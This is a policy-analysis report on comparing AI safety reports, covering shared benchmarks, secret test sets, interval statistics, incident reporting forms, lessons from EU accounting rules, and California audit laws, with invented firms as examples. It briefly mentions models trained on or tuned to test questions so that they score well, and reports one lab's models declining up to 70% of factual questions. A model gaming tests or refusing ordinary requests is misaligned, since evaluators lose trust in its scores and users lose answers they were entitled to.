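MLCommons, an industry consortium, released a shared safety test called AILuminate in December 2024. It sends each system thousands of requests in 12 hazard categories, including suicide and self-harm, and automated graders count the unacceptable answers. Most grades depend on how the system's rate of unacceptable answers compares with that of a reference system built from openly available models. If the reference system's rate were 2%, a system would be "Very Good" below 1%, "Good" from 1% to 3%, "Fair" up to 6% and "Poor" above that. "Excellent" requires a rate below 0.1%, regardless of the reference system's rate.

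A relative grade helps readers who don't know whether 1.5% is high. Among the first systems tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku earned "Very Good" and OpenAI's GPT-4o earned "Good". But the bands are wide. With the same reference, a product that fails on 0.2% of requests and one that fails on 0.9% would both be "Very Good", though the second fails more than four times as often. The first version also tested single requests, but a conversation with a person in crisis may go wrong only after twenty messages.

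Government institutes have run joint exercises to check whether their methods agree. In one published in 2025, members of the International Network tested two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages with more than 6,000 translated prompts. Human reviewers also checked the automated graders. Both the strength of the models' safeguards and the reliability of the graders varied with the language and the type of harm. A crisis service in Kenya could therefore learn little from a refusal rate its supplier had measured in English.

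In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far fewer but gave more wrong answers. Which company looked better therefore depended on whether refusals or wrong answers were counted. OpenAI cautioned that the comparison was not exactly like-for-like, because each company had different access to the other's models and knew its own much better.

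Small firms could copy this idea cheaply. If Tidewell and a rival crisis service each wrote 50 test conversations and ran all 100 on both products, a hospital could compare the two products' scores on the same test. Neither firm could fill the test with conversations that suited its own product.

A shared test can still be wrong for a particular use. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another NIST draft, which helps organisations design their own evaluations instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests". Firms with the same use can combine the two approaches by sharing a short test and adding their own questions to it.

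### Secret questions and claims that outsiders cannot check

Testers have good reasons to keep some questions secret. A model trained on the questions and answers can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. A company can also adjust its product to the test, for instance by blocking those exact requests. Some questions about biological weapons would themselves help an attacker.

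MLCommons addresses the first two problems by publishing one set of prompts for practice and withholding another for official grades. NIST has begun a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test* reports. NIST warned against drawing strong conclusions from early results because the programme began with few datasets and tasks.

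A score is harder to interpret when the test is secret. Reed and colleagues point to Anthropic's report on Claude 4, which included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Readers could not tell whether the test measured recall of facts or the ability to plan. STREAM recommends publishing one example question with dangerous details removed, which reveals little and shows readers how hard the questions are.

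*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Anyone claiming in a paper that an advanced model is safe enough, or below a danger threshold, would have to list each such claim and choose one of three levels of disclosure. Normally they would publish the prompts, scoring rules and model version. If publishing this material would be dangerous, they would show it to a confidential panel instead. If even the panel could not see it, they could mention the result as background but not as evidence that the model was safe to release.

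They would also have to state which version they tested, in what environment and with which safeguards, and how uncertain the results are, including confidence intervals for all numerical claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues considered the objection that companies would publish elsewhere, and replied that companies want the credibility of peer review. They added that readers learn something about a company's claim when the company cannot show its evidence even in confidence.

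That reply is weaker for model reports, which companies publish on their own websites without peer review. The confidential panel would also start small, with at most five papers a year. But a safety template could adopt the central rule without a panel. It would ask who outside the company has seen the test, and a company could base only a modest claim on a test that no outsider had seen. If Orrery answered "nobody", it could report its biology score but not cite it as proof that the model was safe.

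### How many tests are enough

Suppose now that Tidewell and Orrery run the same kind of test with the same grader. Tidewell's product fails 4 of 50 tests, or 8%, and Orrery's fails 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Tidewell looks worse, but 50 tests give only a rough idea of the true rate. A standard way to find the 95% interval, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result, is Wilson's formula, in which p is the observed rate, n is the number of tests and z is 1.96:

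[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

This gives a range of about 3% to 19% for Tidewell and about 4% to 6.5% for Orrery. Tidewell's true rate could be anywhere from 2 points better to 14 points worse than Orrery's, so nobody can rank the products on this evidence.

If the true rates were 8% and 5%, each firm would need roughly 1,060 tests to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running that many tests costs little, but a counsellor who spent three minutes on each answer would need 53 hours to check Tidewell's. An automated grader could do most of the checking if she reviewed a sample.

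Repeating a test question adds less information than asking a new one, because a product that fails a question once will often fail it again. If Tidewell ran its 50 tests 20 times each, it would have 1,000 results. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same question, these would provide about as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or 95, separate questions. The template should therefore include both the number of different questions and the number of runs.

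Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) developed a statistical model that separates these sources of variation and estimates how hard each question is. Their agency, NIST, illustrated the method with data from 22 AI models on three benchmarks and reported that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Tidewell doesn't need such an elaborate method, but a body that compares hundreds of results would benefit from it.

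A firm that wants a clean record also benefits from running fewer tests. A product that fails 5% of the time has an 8% chance of passing 50 tests in a row and a 60% chance of passing ten. Ranking firms by failure rate would therefore give an unscrupulous firm a reason to stop after ten tests. Ranking them by the upper end of the interval would avoid this. No failures in 50 tests is consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%, and no failures in ten with a rate of up to about 28%, so a firm would improve its ranking by testing more.

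### Total harm, rate and severity

Size affects incident counts even more than test scores. Suppose both firms use the same definition of an incident and report these figures for one quarter:

| | Orrery | Tidewell |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 200 | 1 |
| Uses | 2 billion | 500,000 |
| Incidents per million uses | 0.1 | 2 |
| 95% interval for that rate | 0.09 to 0.11 | 0.05 to 11 |

Tidewell's incident rate is 20 times Orrery's, even though Orrery had 200 times as many incidents. But Tidewell's rate is based on a single incident. If its long-run average were only 0.025 incidents a quarter, it would have at least one in about 2.5% of quarters. If the average were 5.6, it would have at most one in about 2.5% of quarters. Dividing these averages by Tidewell's half a million uses a quarter gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 to 11 incidents per million uses, which includes Orrery's rate.

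Waiting for more data would not help much. To show with 95% confidence that its incident rate was below 0.1 per million, Tidewell would need about 30 million uses without an incident. At 500,000 uses a quarter, that would take 15 years, and the product would have changed many times by then. For a small firm, test results and facts about safeguards are more informative than the incident rate.

A regulator can use total harm to see where most people are being hurt. Even if Orrery's product is very safe per use, fixing a fault that causes half of its incidents would prevent 100 a quarter. The rate per use is closer to what a customer wants to know, the chance that something will go wrong for one person. Neither the total nor the rate shows severity. Orrery's 200 incidents could be wrong dosages that users noticed in time, while Tidewell's one could be a death. A template should require developers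 to report incidents separately for each level of severity, because combining them into one score would require somebody to decide how many noticed mistakes equal a death.

Even the rate can be misleading when two firms serve different people. Suppose 3 million of Orrery's 2 billion uses came from people in crisis, and 60 of its 200 incidents happened to them. Its rate for those people would be 20 per million, which a hospital would compare with Tidewell's 2. Orrery would look worse in that comparison, although its overall rate was a twentieth of Tidewell's.

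The firms also have to count "uses" in the same way. If Orrery counted conversations and Tidewell counted messages, their rates would not be comparable. At 20 messages to a conversation, Tidewell's 500,000 messages would be 25,000 conversations, and counting conversations instead would raise its rate from 2 to 40 per million without any change in the service.

### Better monitoring finds more incidents

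A firm can report only the incidents it finds. Suppose 100 Tidewell users receive dangerous answers in one year and the firm detects 20 of the cases. The next year it improves its product and hires staff to review conversations. Only 90 users receive dangerous answers, but the firm detects 72 of the cases. Its count has more than tripled while its service has become safer. A rival that reviews no conversations might report only three incidents.

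To compare incident counts, readers need to know how each firm looks for incidents. The template could have firms report what share of conversations a person or program reviews, how many incidents they learned of from user complaints and how many from their own checks, and whether any of this changed during the year. Firms could also plant made-up dangerous conversations in the records and report how many their reviewers caught.

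If a firm has two separate ways of finding incidents, it can estimate how many it missed. Say complaints reveal 30 incidents and staff reviews reveal 40, with 12 on both lists. The reviews caught 12 of the 30 known from complaints, or 40%. If they caught the same share of all incidents, the total was 40 / 0.4 = 100. The firm found 58 different incidents, so it probably missed about 42. Biologists use the same method to count fish. The method assumes that the two lists are independent, but often they aren't, because obvious incidents tend to appear on both. The true total would then be higher than the estimate.

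### A common form for each incident

The most developed template for reporting single events is the OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025). It has 29 criteria, seven of them required, covering the event, the harm, the people affected, the industry, and the data, model and task involved. The OECD distinguishes an incident, in which an AI system led to harm, from a hazard, in which it plausibly could have. The case of Tidewell's user, who received a dangerous answer but came to no harm, would be a hazard under those definitions. Counting the two separately would keep a firm that records its near misses carefully from looking more harmful than one that ignores them.

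A short required part suits small firms and lets them report quickly, before they know the cause. But firms may leave blank the optional fields that readers most need. Suppose an update to Orrery's model causes one dangerous answer at each of 30 small firms. If they all name the model in their reports, a regulator can connect the incidents and call Orrery the same week, but if none of them does, the incidents will look unrelated.

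A safety template could keep the OECD's division but move a few fields into the required part. This is how Tidewell might report its near miss:

| Field | Status | Tidewell's entry |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, and when | Required | Chat recommended a dangerous dose, Saturday 14 November 2026 |
| Incident or hazard | Required | Hazard; the user did not take the medicine |
| Harm, actual and possible | Required | None; possible death |
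| Product and underlying model | Required | Crisis chat 4.1; Orrery's June model |
| How the firm found out | Required | User's message, read on Monday |
| Cause | Optional at first, required after 30 days | Filter did not recognise the medicine's brand name |
| Similar events at other firms | Optional | Not known |
| Shared reference number | Added by the body that collects reports | Links this report to any that Orrery files |

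The reference number prevents double counting, since Orrery and Tidewell may both report the same event. Once a quarter, each firm would report how many times people used its product and the unit it counted in, so that readers could work out incident rates themselves. The form doesn't ask for this number because each form covers a single event, and usage is counted over a period.

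## Whether legal mandates, enforcement and audits make reports comparable

Firms may ignore even a well-designed form, or fill it in carelessly. Governments can make reports compulsory, fine firms that break the rules, or require an independent check, which accountants call assurance. The best evidence on whether these measures make reports comparable comes from accounting. In 2005 the EU made listed companies replace national accounting rules with International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), partly so that investors could compare accounts across borders.

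### The EU's switch to common rules

Yip and Young studied the switch to common accounting rules in 17 European countries. They used a version of the De Franco measure, the share-price reaction to other firms' results, and a comparison of the information in earnings and in the book value of equity. They concluded that accounts had become more comparable across countries. Similar firms looked more alike but different firms did not, so the common rules seemed to have avoided false similarity.

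Cascino and Gassen found less encouraging results among 9,848 listed firms in 29 countries, 14 of which adopted IFRS. They compared 2001–2004 with 2005–2008 and accounted for how much adopting IFRS had changed the differences between each pair of countries' rules. By their count, British rules became identical to German ones but slightly less like American ones. If common rules make accounts comparable, British accounts should have become easier to compare with German accounts and slightly harder with American ones.

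The study ranked pairs of firms within each industry by comparability, on a scale of 0 to 100. Pairs affected by the switch averaged 50.6 beforehand. Compared with pairs from countries that kept their own rules, the affected pairs gained only 0.7 points, which could easily be chance.

A difference in method may explain much of the disagreement. When Cascino and Gassen repeated the share-price test, they found no significant effect. They pointed out that Yip and Young had followed adopting countries over time without a control group. Suppose comparability rose by 5 points in countries that adopted IFRS and by 4 points elsewhere, perhaps because investors everywhere were demanding clearer accounts. A before-and-after study would estimate the effect of IFRS at 5 points, while a study with a control group would estimate it at 1. Cascino and Gassen also had more data for this test, with 3,463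 yearly results against 939.

The studies agree more on which firms benefited. Yip and Young found some evidence that the improvement depended on the institutions around a firm, and Cascino and Gassen examined this in detail.

### Which firms followed the rules

Cascino and Gassen checked the 2006 annual reports of 136 German and 153 Italian firms against 39 questions. Thirteen covered whether a firm had measured items such as leases and pensions as IFRS required, and 26 covered whether it had disclosed the required details. Most firms in both countries followed the measurement rules, but they complied much less with the disclosure rules. That is a bad sign for safety reports, which consist almost entirely of disclosures.

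Larger firms and firms with a leading auditor disclosed more. In Italy, firms with a leading auditor scored about 24 percentage points higher than other firms, although careful firms may be more likely to choose leading auditors. Government ownership was associated with better disclosure in Germany and worse in Italy.

Firms in southern Italy disclosed less than firms in the north, but there was no similar gap between eastern and western Germany. Cascino and Gassen thought that southern Italian firms had less need of a public report because they passed on information through long-standing personal relationships. AI suppliers that inform their customers through private contracts may neglect a public template for the same reason.

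The hand-collected data covered only two countries, so Cascino and Gassen built a rough index of incentives to comply for the international sample, using auditor type, board independence and government ownership. When both firms in a pair scored above the median, IFRS raised their comparability by 6.5 points, from an average rank of 56.1. This sizeable effect suggests that some firms made a real gain even though the overall average was small. It does not prove that incentives caused the gain, because firms with independent boards may differ from others in many ways.

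In *Are Reporting Incentives and Accounting Standards Substitutes or Complements in Achieving Accounting Comparability?*, Jayaraman and Verdi (2014) similarly concluded that incentives and standards are complements, so each improves comparability more where the other is strong.

The same legal duty could therefore affect AI firms very differently. Investors, board members and journalists read Orrery's reports closely, but if Tidewell leaves a field blank, perhaps nobody will notice until a hospital asks about it. A law requiring both to report might improve Orrery's reports but barely change Tidewell's, unless hospitals refused to buy from crisis services with incomplete reports.

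### Listed firms and their private neighbours

The EU's mandate covered listed firms, while many private firms kept following national rules. Cascino and Gassen matched listed firms with private firms of similar size and profitability in the same country and industry, then asked whether the two kinds of firm had become harder to compare with each other.

Before the switch, the accounts of a listed firm and a private firm were more comparable if both were from the same country. Afterwards, the comparability of same-country pairs fell by about 5 points relative to pairs from different countries, which eliminated that advantage. A German bank that lent to both a listed and a private machine maker now had to deal with two sets of rules.

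| Firms compared | Control group | Effect on rank |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of listed firms | Listed firms in countries without IFRS | +0.7, not significant |
| Listed firms with strong incentives to comply | Listed firms in countries without IFRS | +6.5 |
| Listed firms with strong incentives to comply | Private firms | +10.4 |
| A listed and a private firm in the same country | A listed and a private firm in different countries | −5, marginally significant |

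Cascino and Gassen found that listed firms became less comparable only with private firms from their own country. This makes the split in the rules a more likely cause than a more favourable explanation they considered, that IFRS had revealed real differences between listed and private firms that national rules had hidden. Those differences should have made listed firms less comparable with private firms everywhere. Cascino and Gassen were cautious about this result, partly because they had no control group of countries without IFRS for this test.

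The result suggests that an AI law covering only large developers could make them harder to compare with small ones. Suppose Orrery and Larkfield, the start-up with the translation model, both fill in the OECD's voluntary form. A new law then makes Orrery report under different headings and definitions, and Orrery stops filling in the voluntary form because its staff see no point in doing the work twice. Officials can now compare Orrery more easily with other large developers, but they no longer have a form that both Orrery and Larkfield fill in.

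Most AI developers have never used a shared reporting form, so they have less comparability to lose than European companies had. Legislators can also avoid this loss by using the same definitions for large and small developers. If California requires developers to count only severe incidents while the shared form also includes near misses, Orrery could report both numbers from the same records.

### Enforcement that arrived with the rules

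Several European countries tightened their supervision of company accounts at about the time they adopted IFRS. Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, tried to separate the effects of the two changes on liquidity, which is how cheaply and easily investors can trade a firm's shares. Liquidity tends to improve when investors trust the firm's accounts.

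Liquidity improved mainly in five countries that had substantially changed enforcement at about the same time: Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK. Countries that adopted IFRS without such changes saw little benefit, even those that already had strong legal systems. Firms that faced stricter enforcement but did not switch to IFRS at that time had similar gains. This is fairly strong evidence that earlier studies had credited the new standards with effects that came largely from enforcement, or from something else that changed at the same time.

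Cascino and Gassen found that IFRS improved comparability, not just liquidity, more in countries with stricter enforcement. But the effect was sizeable only when they did not control for country, so they could not separate enforcement from other national differences.

A government that introduces an AI reporting template and hires inspectors in the same year will also struggle to tell which one helped. It could avoid this by choosing half the reporting firms at random for inspection in the first year. If the inspected firms' next reports were more complete and agreed better with outside tests than the other firms' reports, officials would have good evidence for paying for more inspectors. If both halves improved equally, the more likely cause would be the template or something else that affected every firm.

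### Whether compulsory reports change conduct

A firm may also respond to a disclosure rule by changing what it does. The clearest evidence comes from American mines. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, mine owners registered with the SEC must include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. Almost all of this information was already public on a government website, so the law mainly changed where it appeared and who was likely to see it.

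*The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett, 2017) compared these mines with mines whose owners were not registered with the SEC. Citations for safety violations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, while labour productivity fell by about 0.9%. Mines can lower their injury counts by reporting fewer injuries, but government inspectors issue the citations, which also fell.

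Showing investors safety facts can therefore be enough to change behaviour. But inspectors visited the mines regularly and recorded violations in the same categories everywhere, so a reader could compare one mine with another. AI developers have no such inspections and mostly describe their own tests in their own words. The mining result is thus better evidence for publishing inspectors' findings than for asking companies to describe themselves.

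Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2021) reviewed the wider evidence in *Mandatory CSR and Sustainability Reporting*. They expected mandates to change companies' behavior as well as their reports, though not always as legislators intended. They also doubted that standards alone would make sustainability reports comparable, because companies have much discretion in applying them and enforcement is difficult. Standards for AI safety reports are at least as hard to enforce, since an auditor can check an electricity bill more easily than a claim that a model gives no useful help with weapons.

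It may be especially hard to tell whether California's SB 53 has changed what companies do. Before the law took effect, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said the companies it covered were "basically already doing these things", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025). *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that the more ambitious state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. If a company published a safety framework both before and after 2026, the framework alone does not show that the law had any effect.

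A law that copies current practice could still stop companies from abandoning that practice. SB 53 only partly does this. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a "material modification" it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, as DLA Piper (2025) explains. The law does not define "material modification". Orrery could therefore weaken a promise if it published a reason, or say nothing if its lawyers considered the change minor.

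### California's law in its first year

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an assessment of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, reported that these frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. Readers most need these details when they compare two companies.

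SB 53 sets no standard form, so a company can spread its promises over several documents. Anthropic wrote a separate framework for the law in December 2025 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy. A reader who compares Anthropic with a rival that has only one document must first work out which of Anthropic's promises the state can enforce.

California's attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks the law for up to $1 million per violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. There appears to have been no public enforcement case by early December 2026.

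Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to check compliance with the law. It expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) also argues that the law requires companies to disclose their intentions but does not verify that they carry them out.

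In an early dispute, the Controlplane Labs blog post *They asked for regulation* accuses OpenAI of failing its first test under the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, a model OpenAI itself had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. The accusation is not evidence of a violation. Settling it would require comparing the exact commitments in the framework with OpenAI's internal records, which outsiders cannot see.

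*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside can check. But it argues that the incentive to mislead is weak, because published frameworks create a written record that regulators can use to hold the company accountable if a claim later proves false.

That argument works only if a company has written something precise enough to be proved false. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, which makes precise promises risky. Suppose Orrery promises to spend 400 hours testing whether its model gives help with biological weapons, and completes 380. A rival promises "appropriate testing" and spends 40 hours. Orrery has broken its framework, but the rival can say it kept its promise. A competent lawyer would advise Orrery to use the rival's wording next year, and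 the two frameworks would then be equally uninformative. The state could prevent this by requiring both companies to report the hours they spent, whatever they had promised.

The state's own data will do little to help the public compare developers, because incident reports and summaries of internal risk are confidential. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on incidents, with the data anonymized and combined. If the office reported six incidents, readers would not know whether they occurred at one company or six.

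The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 guide, *Trust but Verify*, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. It treats the level of detail in frameworks and the handling of incident reports as open choices. It also urges California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI and to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. So far, companies are much further along with their part of the bargain than the state is. Some of the guide's contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the outcome, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.

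### When a fine is cheaper than an answer

Penalties affect comparability because they influence which questions companies answer. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) examines laws that require developers to describe their training data, including California's AB 2013. A developer that discloses its sources may be sued over copyright or privacy. One that omits the disclosure risks a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation under California's unfair competition law. A company that had used pirated books might rationally prefer paying the penalty to disclosing them, even if a court counted many violations.

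Readers would then get full answers from the developers with the least to hide and vague ones from the rest. A regulator could offer to keep the sensitive parts confidential, but that would not protect a company if the same regulator could sue it. Raising the penalty for silence would be more reliable, as long as the penalty exceeded the harm to the company from answering honestly.

The EU's penalties are much larger. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Orrery's turnover were $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, or 600 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also demand documents and test a model itself, so it does not have to rely on whistleblowers.

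These powers enforce the AI Act, not its voluntary code of practice. A company that doesn't sign the code must still show that it meets the Act's requirements, but it can choose how. The code gives signatories a shared list of topics, so their reports should be easier to compare with one another than with a non-signatory's. By December 2026, the Commission had been able to impose fines for only four months, too short a time to judge whether this power had improved the reports.

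### What an auditor would certify

California legislators have repeatedly removed audit requirements from AI bills. An early version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. A version of SB 243, the state's law on companion chatbots, would have required regular audits with public summaries. As of July 2026, the state had not enacted any bill requiring independent audits of AI systems, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813* (2026). Industry groups had argued that the market for AI audits was "virtually non-existent" and had no agreed standards for audits or auditors.

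Illinois requires yearly audits, in which the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, where it did not, and how good its internal controls are. The auditor must also describe the methods used and any conflicts of interest. State officials can see the full report, while the public gets a high-level summary.

Such an audit would make reports more trustworthy but not necessarily more comparable. Suppose Orrery's framework requires outside testing before every release, and a rival's requires it once a year. An auditor could correctly certify that both had complied, and a customer who saw only the two summaries might think the companies were equally careful. The summaries would be more useful if they included the main requirement the auditor had checked and the result, such as "outside testing before each release: done for 11 of 12 releases".

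In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that large developers give an independent evaluator their unredacted risk report and access to their most capable models. The evaluator would publish its view of the report's reasoning and say whether it disagreed with the company's main claims. If the same evaluator reviewed two companies, readers could see which of each company's claims it had accepted, though the reviews would still depend heavily on the evaluator's judgement.

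Accounting research suggests that the choice of auditor can affect comparability. *Auditor Style and Financial Statement Comparability* (Francis, Pinnuck and Watanabe, 2014) found that two American companies had more comparable earnings when they shared a Big Four auditor than when they had different ones. Each audit firm has its own working rules for applying accounting standards. AI auditors will probably differ more, because they have far fewer shared standards.

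California's governor signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. One, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for certifying "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risk. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets these auditors charge the companies they assess, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also align its procedures with existing auditing standards where practicable, to promote "consistency, comparability, and reliability".

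The final law does less for comparability than the draft legislators considered in July. The draft would have created a commission to publish two sets of standards, one for basic compliance and one for systems that went well beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough about every industry that uses AI. The final version drops the commission and focuses on who is qualified to audit. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, so two certified auditors could test the same product differently and reach different conclusions.

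The certified auditors will have to send the agency and the legislature an annual summary of their standards and methods. With that information, the agency could later make audits more comparable by asking several auditors to assess the same product and publishing where their findings differed.

The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct certain AI audits in California without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must give each client a signed report and avoid financial ties that would impair their independence. They may not seek or accept a job with a client while working on its audit, but the final version omits an earlier draft's ban on taking one for 12 months afterward. An auditor who hopes to join a client after the audit could therefore still have a reason to be lenient.

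The audits these laws cover check the internal controls, processes or systems that a firm needs to comply with state law. An auditor could find that Tidewell has a proper procedure for recording incidents without checking whether its 99% refusal rate is correct. SB 813 also does not require any firm to hire an auditor. New York City's hiring law does make audits compulsory, but they reached only the employers that decided the law covered their tools.

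A new California bill, the Assure Act, would go further by placing third-party safety auditors inside major AI companies. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports that it would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development. State officials could halt a model's training in an emergency, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026). The bill was only days old in early December 2026. An auditor inside a company could see abandoned tests and internal disagreements that a yearly visitor would miss. But auditors who work alongside staff for years may become reluctant to criticise them, so the bill would need rules on how often auditors rotate.

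### What checking would cost a small firm

Audits cost small firms more in proportion to their income. Little evidence exists yet on the price of an AI audit, so these figures are only illustrative. If Tidewell earned $800,000 a year, a $40,000 audit would take 5% of its income. An audit costing Orrery a hundred times as much, $4 million, would take only 0.02% of its $20 billion annual income.

Supervising auditors may make audits more expensive. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) estimated, based on an earlier draft, that running the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If registration fees had to cover $5 million and only 50 auditors registered, each would pay $100,000 a year and pass most of that on to its clients. Large auditors with many clients could absorb the fee more easily than a specialist in crisis services, who might be the better choice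 for Tidewell.

A small firm needs only part of its report audited. For Tidewell, an auditor could check the latest safety test, the counsellors' hours and the incident log. She would rerun a sample of the test conversations, compare the rota with the counsellors' login records and read a random selection of conversations to look for incidents the firm missed. Two days of this work at $200 an hour would cost about $3,200. The audit would cover the answers a hospital most needs and skip the firm's written policies, which may not be very informative at a company of six people.

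Random inspections would cost less still. If the state checked 100 of 1,000 small firms each year at $3,200 each, it would spend $320,000 instead of the $3.2 million needed to check them all. But a firm with a 10% chance of inspection may be tempted to lie. If a false claim about weekend cover brought Tidewell $15,000 in extra sales, the fine would have to exceed $150,000 to make lying unprofitable, even if every inspection uncovered the lie. A fine that size could close the firm, so courts might hesitate to impose it. Sending a correction to every customer would be cheaper for the state and might deter a crisis service more than a fine would.

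The chance of inspection should also depend on how much harm a product could do. Each year, the state could check all ten crisis services and one in a hundred makers of recipe apps. It could also hire one auditor to run the same test conversations on all ten services. That would spread the cost of preparing the test, and hospitals could compare the results directly.

Small firms would save more if customers accepted one another's audits. SB 813 requires the agency to avoid duplicate work, where practicable, by accepting audits that firms have already obtained for similar rules, but private customers have no such duty. If ten hospitals each sent their own auditor to Tidewell at $3,200 a visit, they would together spend $32,000 checking the same rota and log.

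Until a law requires an audit, Tidewell will buy one only if it expects to benefit. Under SB 813, an audit performed to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. For a crisis service that could be sued over a user's death, having that evidence may be a stronger reason to pay for an audit than any fine for a badly completed form.

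## Comparing and rating reports that already exist

Few AI products have had an independent audit, so most readers have to compare whatever reports the companies chose to publish. Suppose a hospital manager is choosing between Tidewell and Hollin, an invented rival with 90 employees. Tidewell has published a six-page letter, and Hollin a forty-page "trust report" full of links. The manager also has Orrery's model report, because some of her patients already use Orrery's general chatbot.

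### Turning unlike reports into one table

The manager should write down her question before she opens any of the reports, or she may end up asking only about what the best-written one covers. The question should be narrow enough to check, such as "If a patient hints at suicide at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, how soon will a person see the message?" rather than "Which service is safest?"

A rater should also decide which documents count and set a cutoff date. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored only safety frameworks and left out model reports, partly because counting everything could have favoured larger companies, which publish more.

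Next she needs a coding sheet, a list of narrow questions with a rule for answering each one. For safety frameworks, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* offers some headings, such as accountability and the timing of evaluations, but they are too broad to code directly. "Accountability" might become "Does the document name someone who can stop a release?" Each answer should include a quotation and page number so that someone else can check it.

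Two people should code every report separately and then settle their differences. Precise questions make agreement much easier. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used detailed rules to score what developers disclose about their large general-purpose models, and its two scorers agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 answers. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had to work from vague promises, such as "advancing privacy", and its scorers agreed on only 75.6% of 480 answers. Both figures include some agreement by chance.

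Software can help with the search. Wan and colleagues built an AI agent to look for information on six companies that had not submitted reports. On average, per company, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 of the 100 questions and missed information they had found on eight. It also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, so a person still has to code what it finds.

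Here is part of the manager's sheet:

| Question | Tidewell | Hollin | Orrery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a counsellor on duty at weekends? | No | Absent | Not applicable |
| Did anyone test the current version on self-harm requests? | No; last test in March, on the previous model | Elsewhere: linked report, June | Yes, June |
| Does the firm count near misses? | Yes | Absent | Yes |
| Who protects the model's weights? | Elsewhere: Orrery's report | Elsewhere: supplier's report | Orrery |

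"Absent" means the report doesn't answer the question, which is different from "no". If the manager gave Hollin the benefit of the doubt about weekends, she would punish Tidewell for its honesty.

Raters should exclude "not applicable" answers from the score. Wang and colleagues instead gave companies full marks for watermarking audio and images even if they made no models that produce either. The average score for that commitment was 92.2% across all companies, but 83.9% among the eight that did make such models.

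When an item is coded "elsewhere", the coder should open the other document, save a dated copy and note whether it contains the answer. Wan and colleagues gave a developer credit for saying that it lacked a piece of information and naming the party that had it, such as a cloud company that knew how much energy a training run had used. A similar rule would be fair to Tidewell, which cannot see Orrery's training data. But the reader still doesn't have the fact, so the sheet should show that the firm only named the source.

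The manager can now compare the two crisis services with each other. She should bring in Orrery afterwards, and only on questions that apply to all three. Suppose 20 questions apply to crisis services, "yes" is always the safer answer, and she has followed up every link:

| | Yes | No | Absent | Score if absent means "no" | Score if absent means "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidewell | 12 | 7 | 1 | 60% | 65% |
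| Hollin | 11 | 1 | 8 | 55% | 95% |

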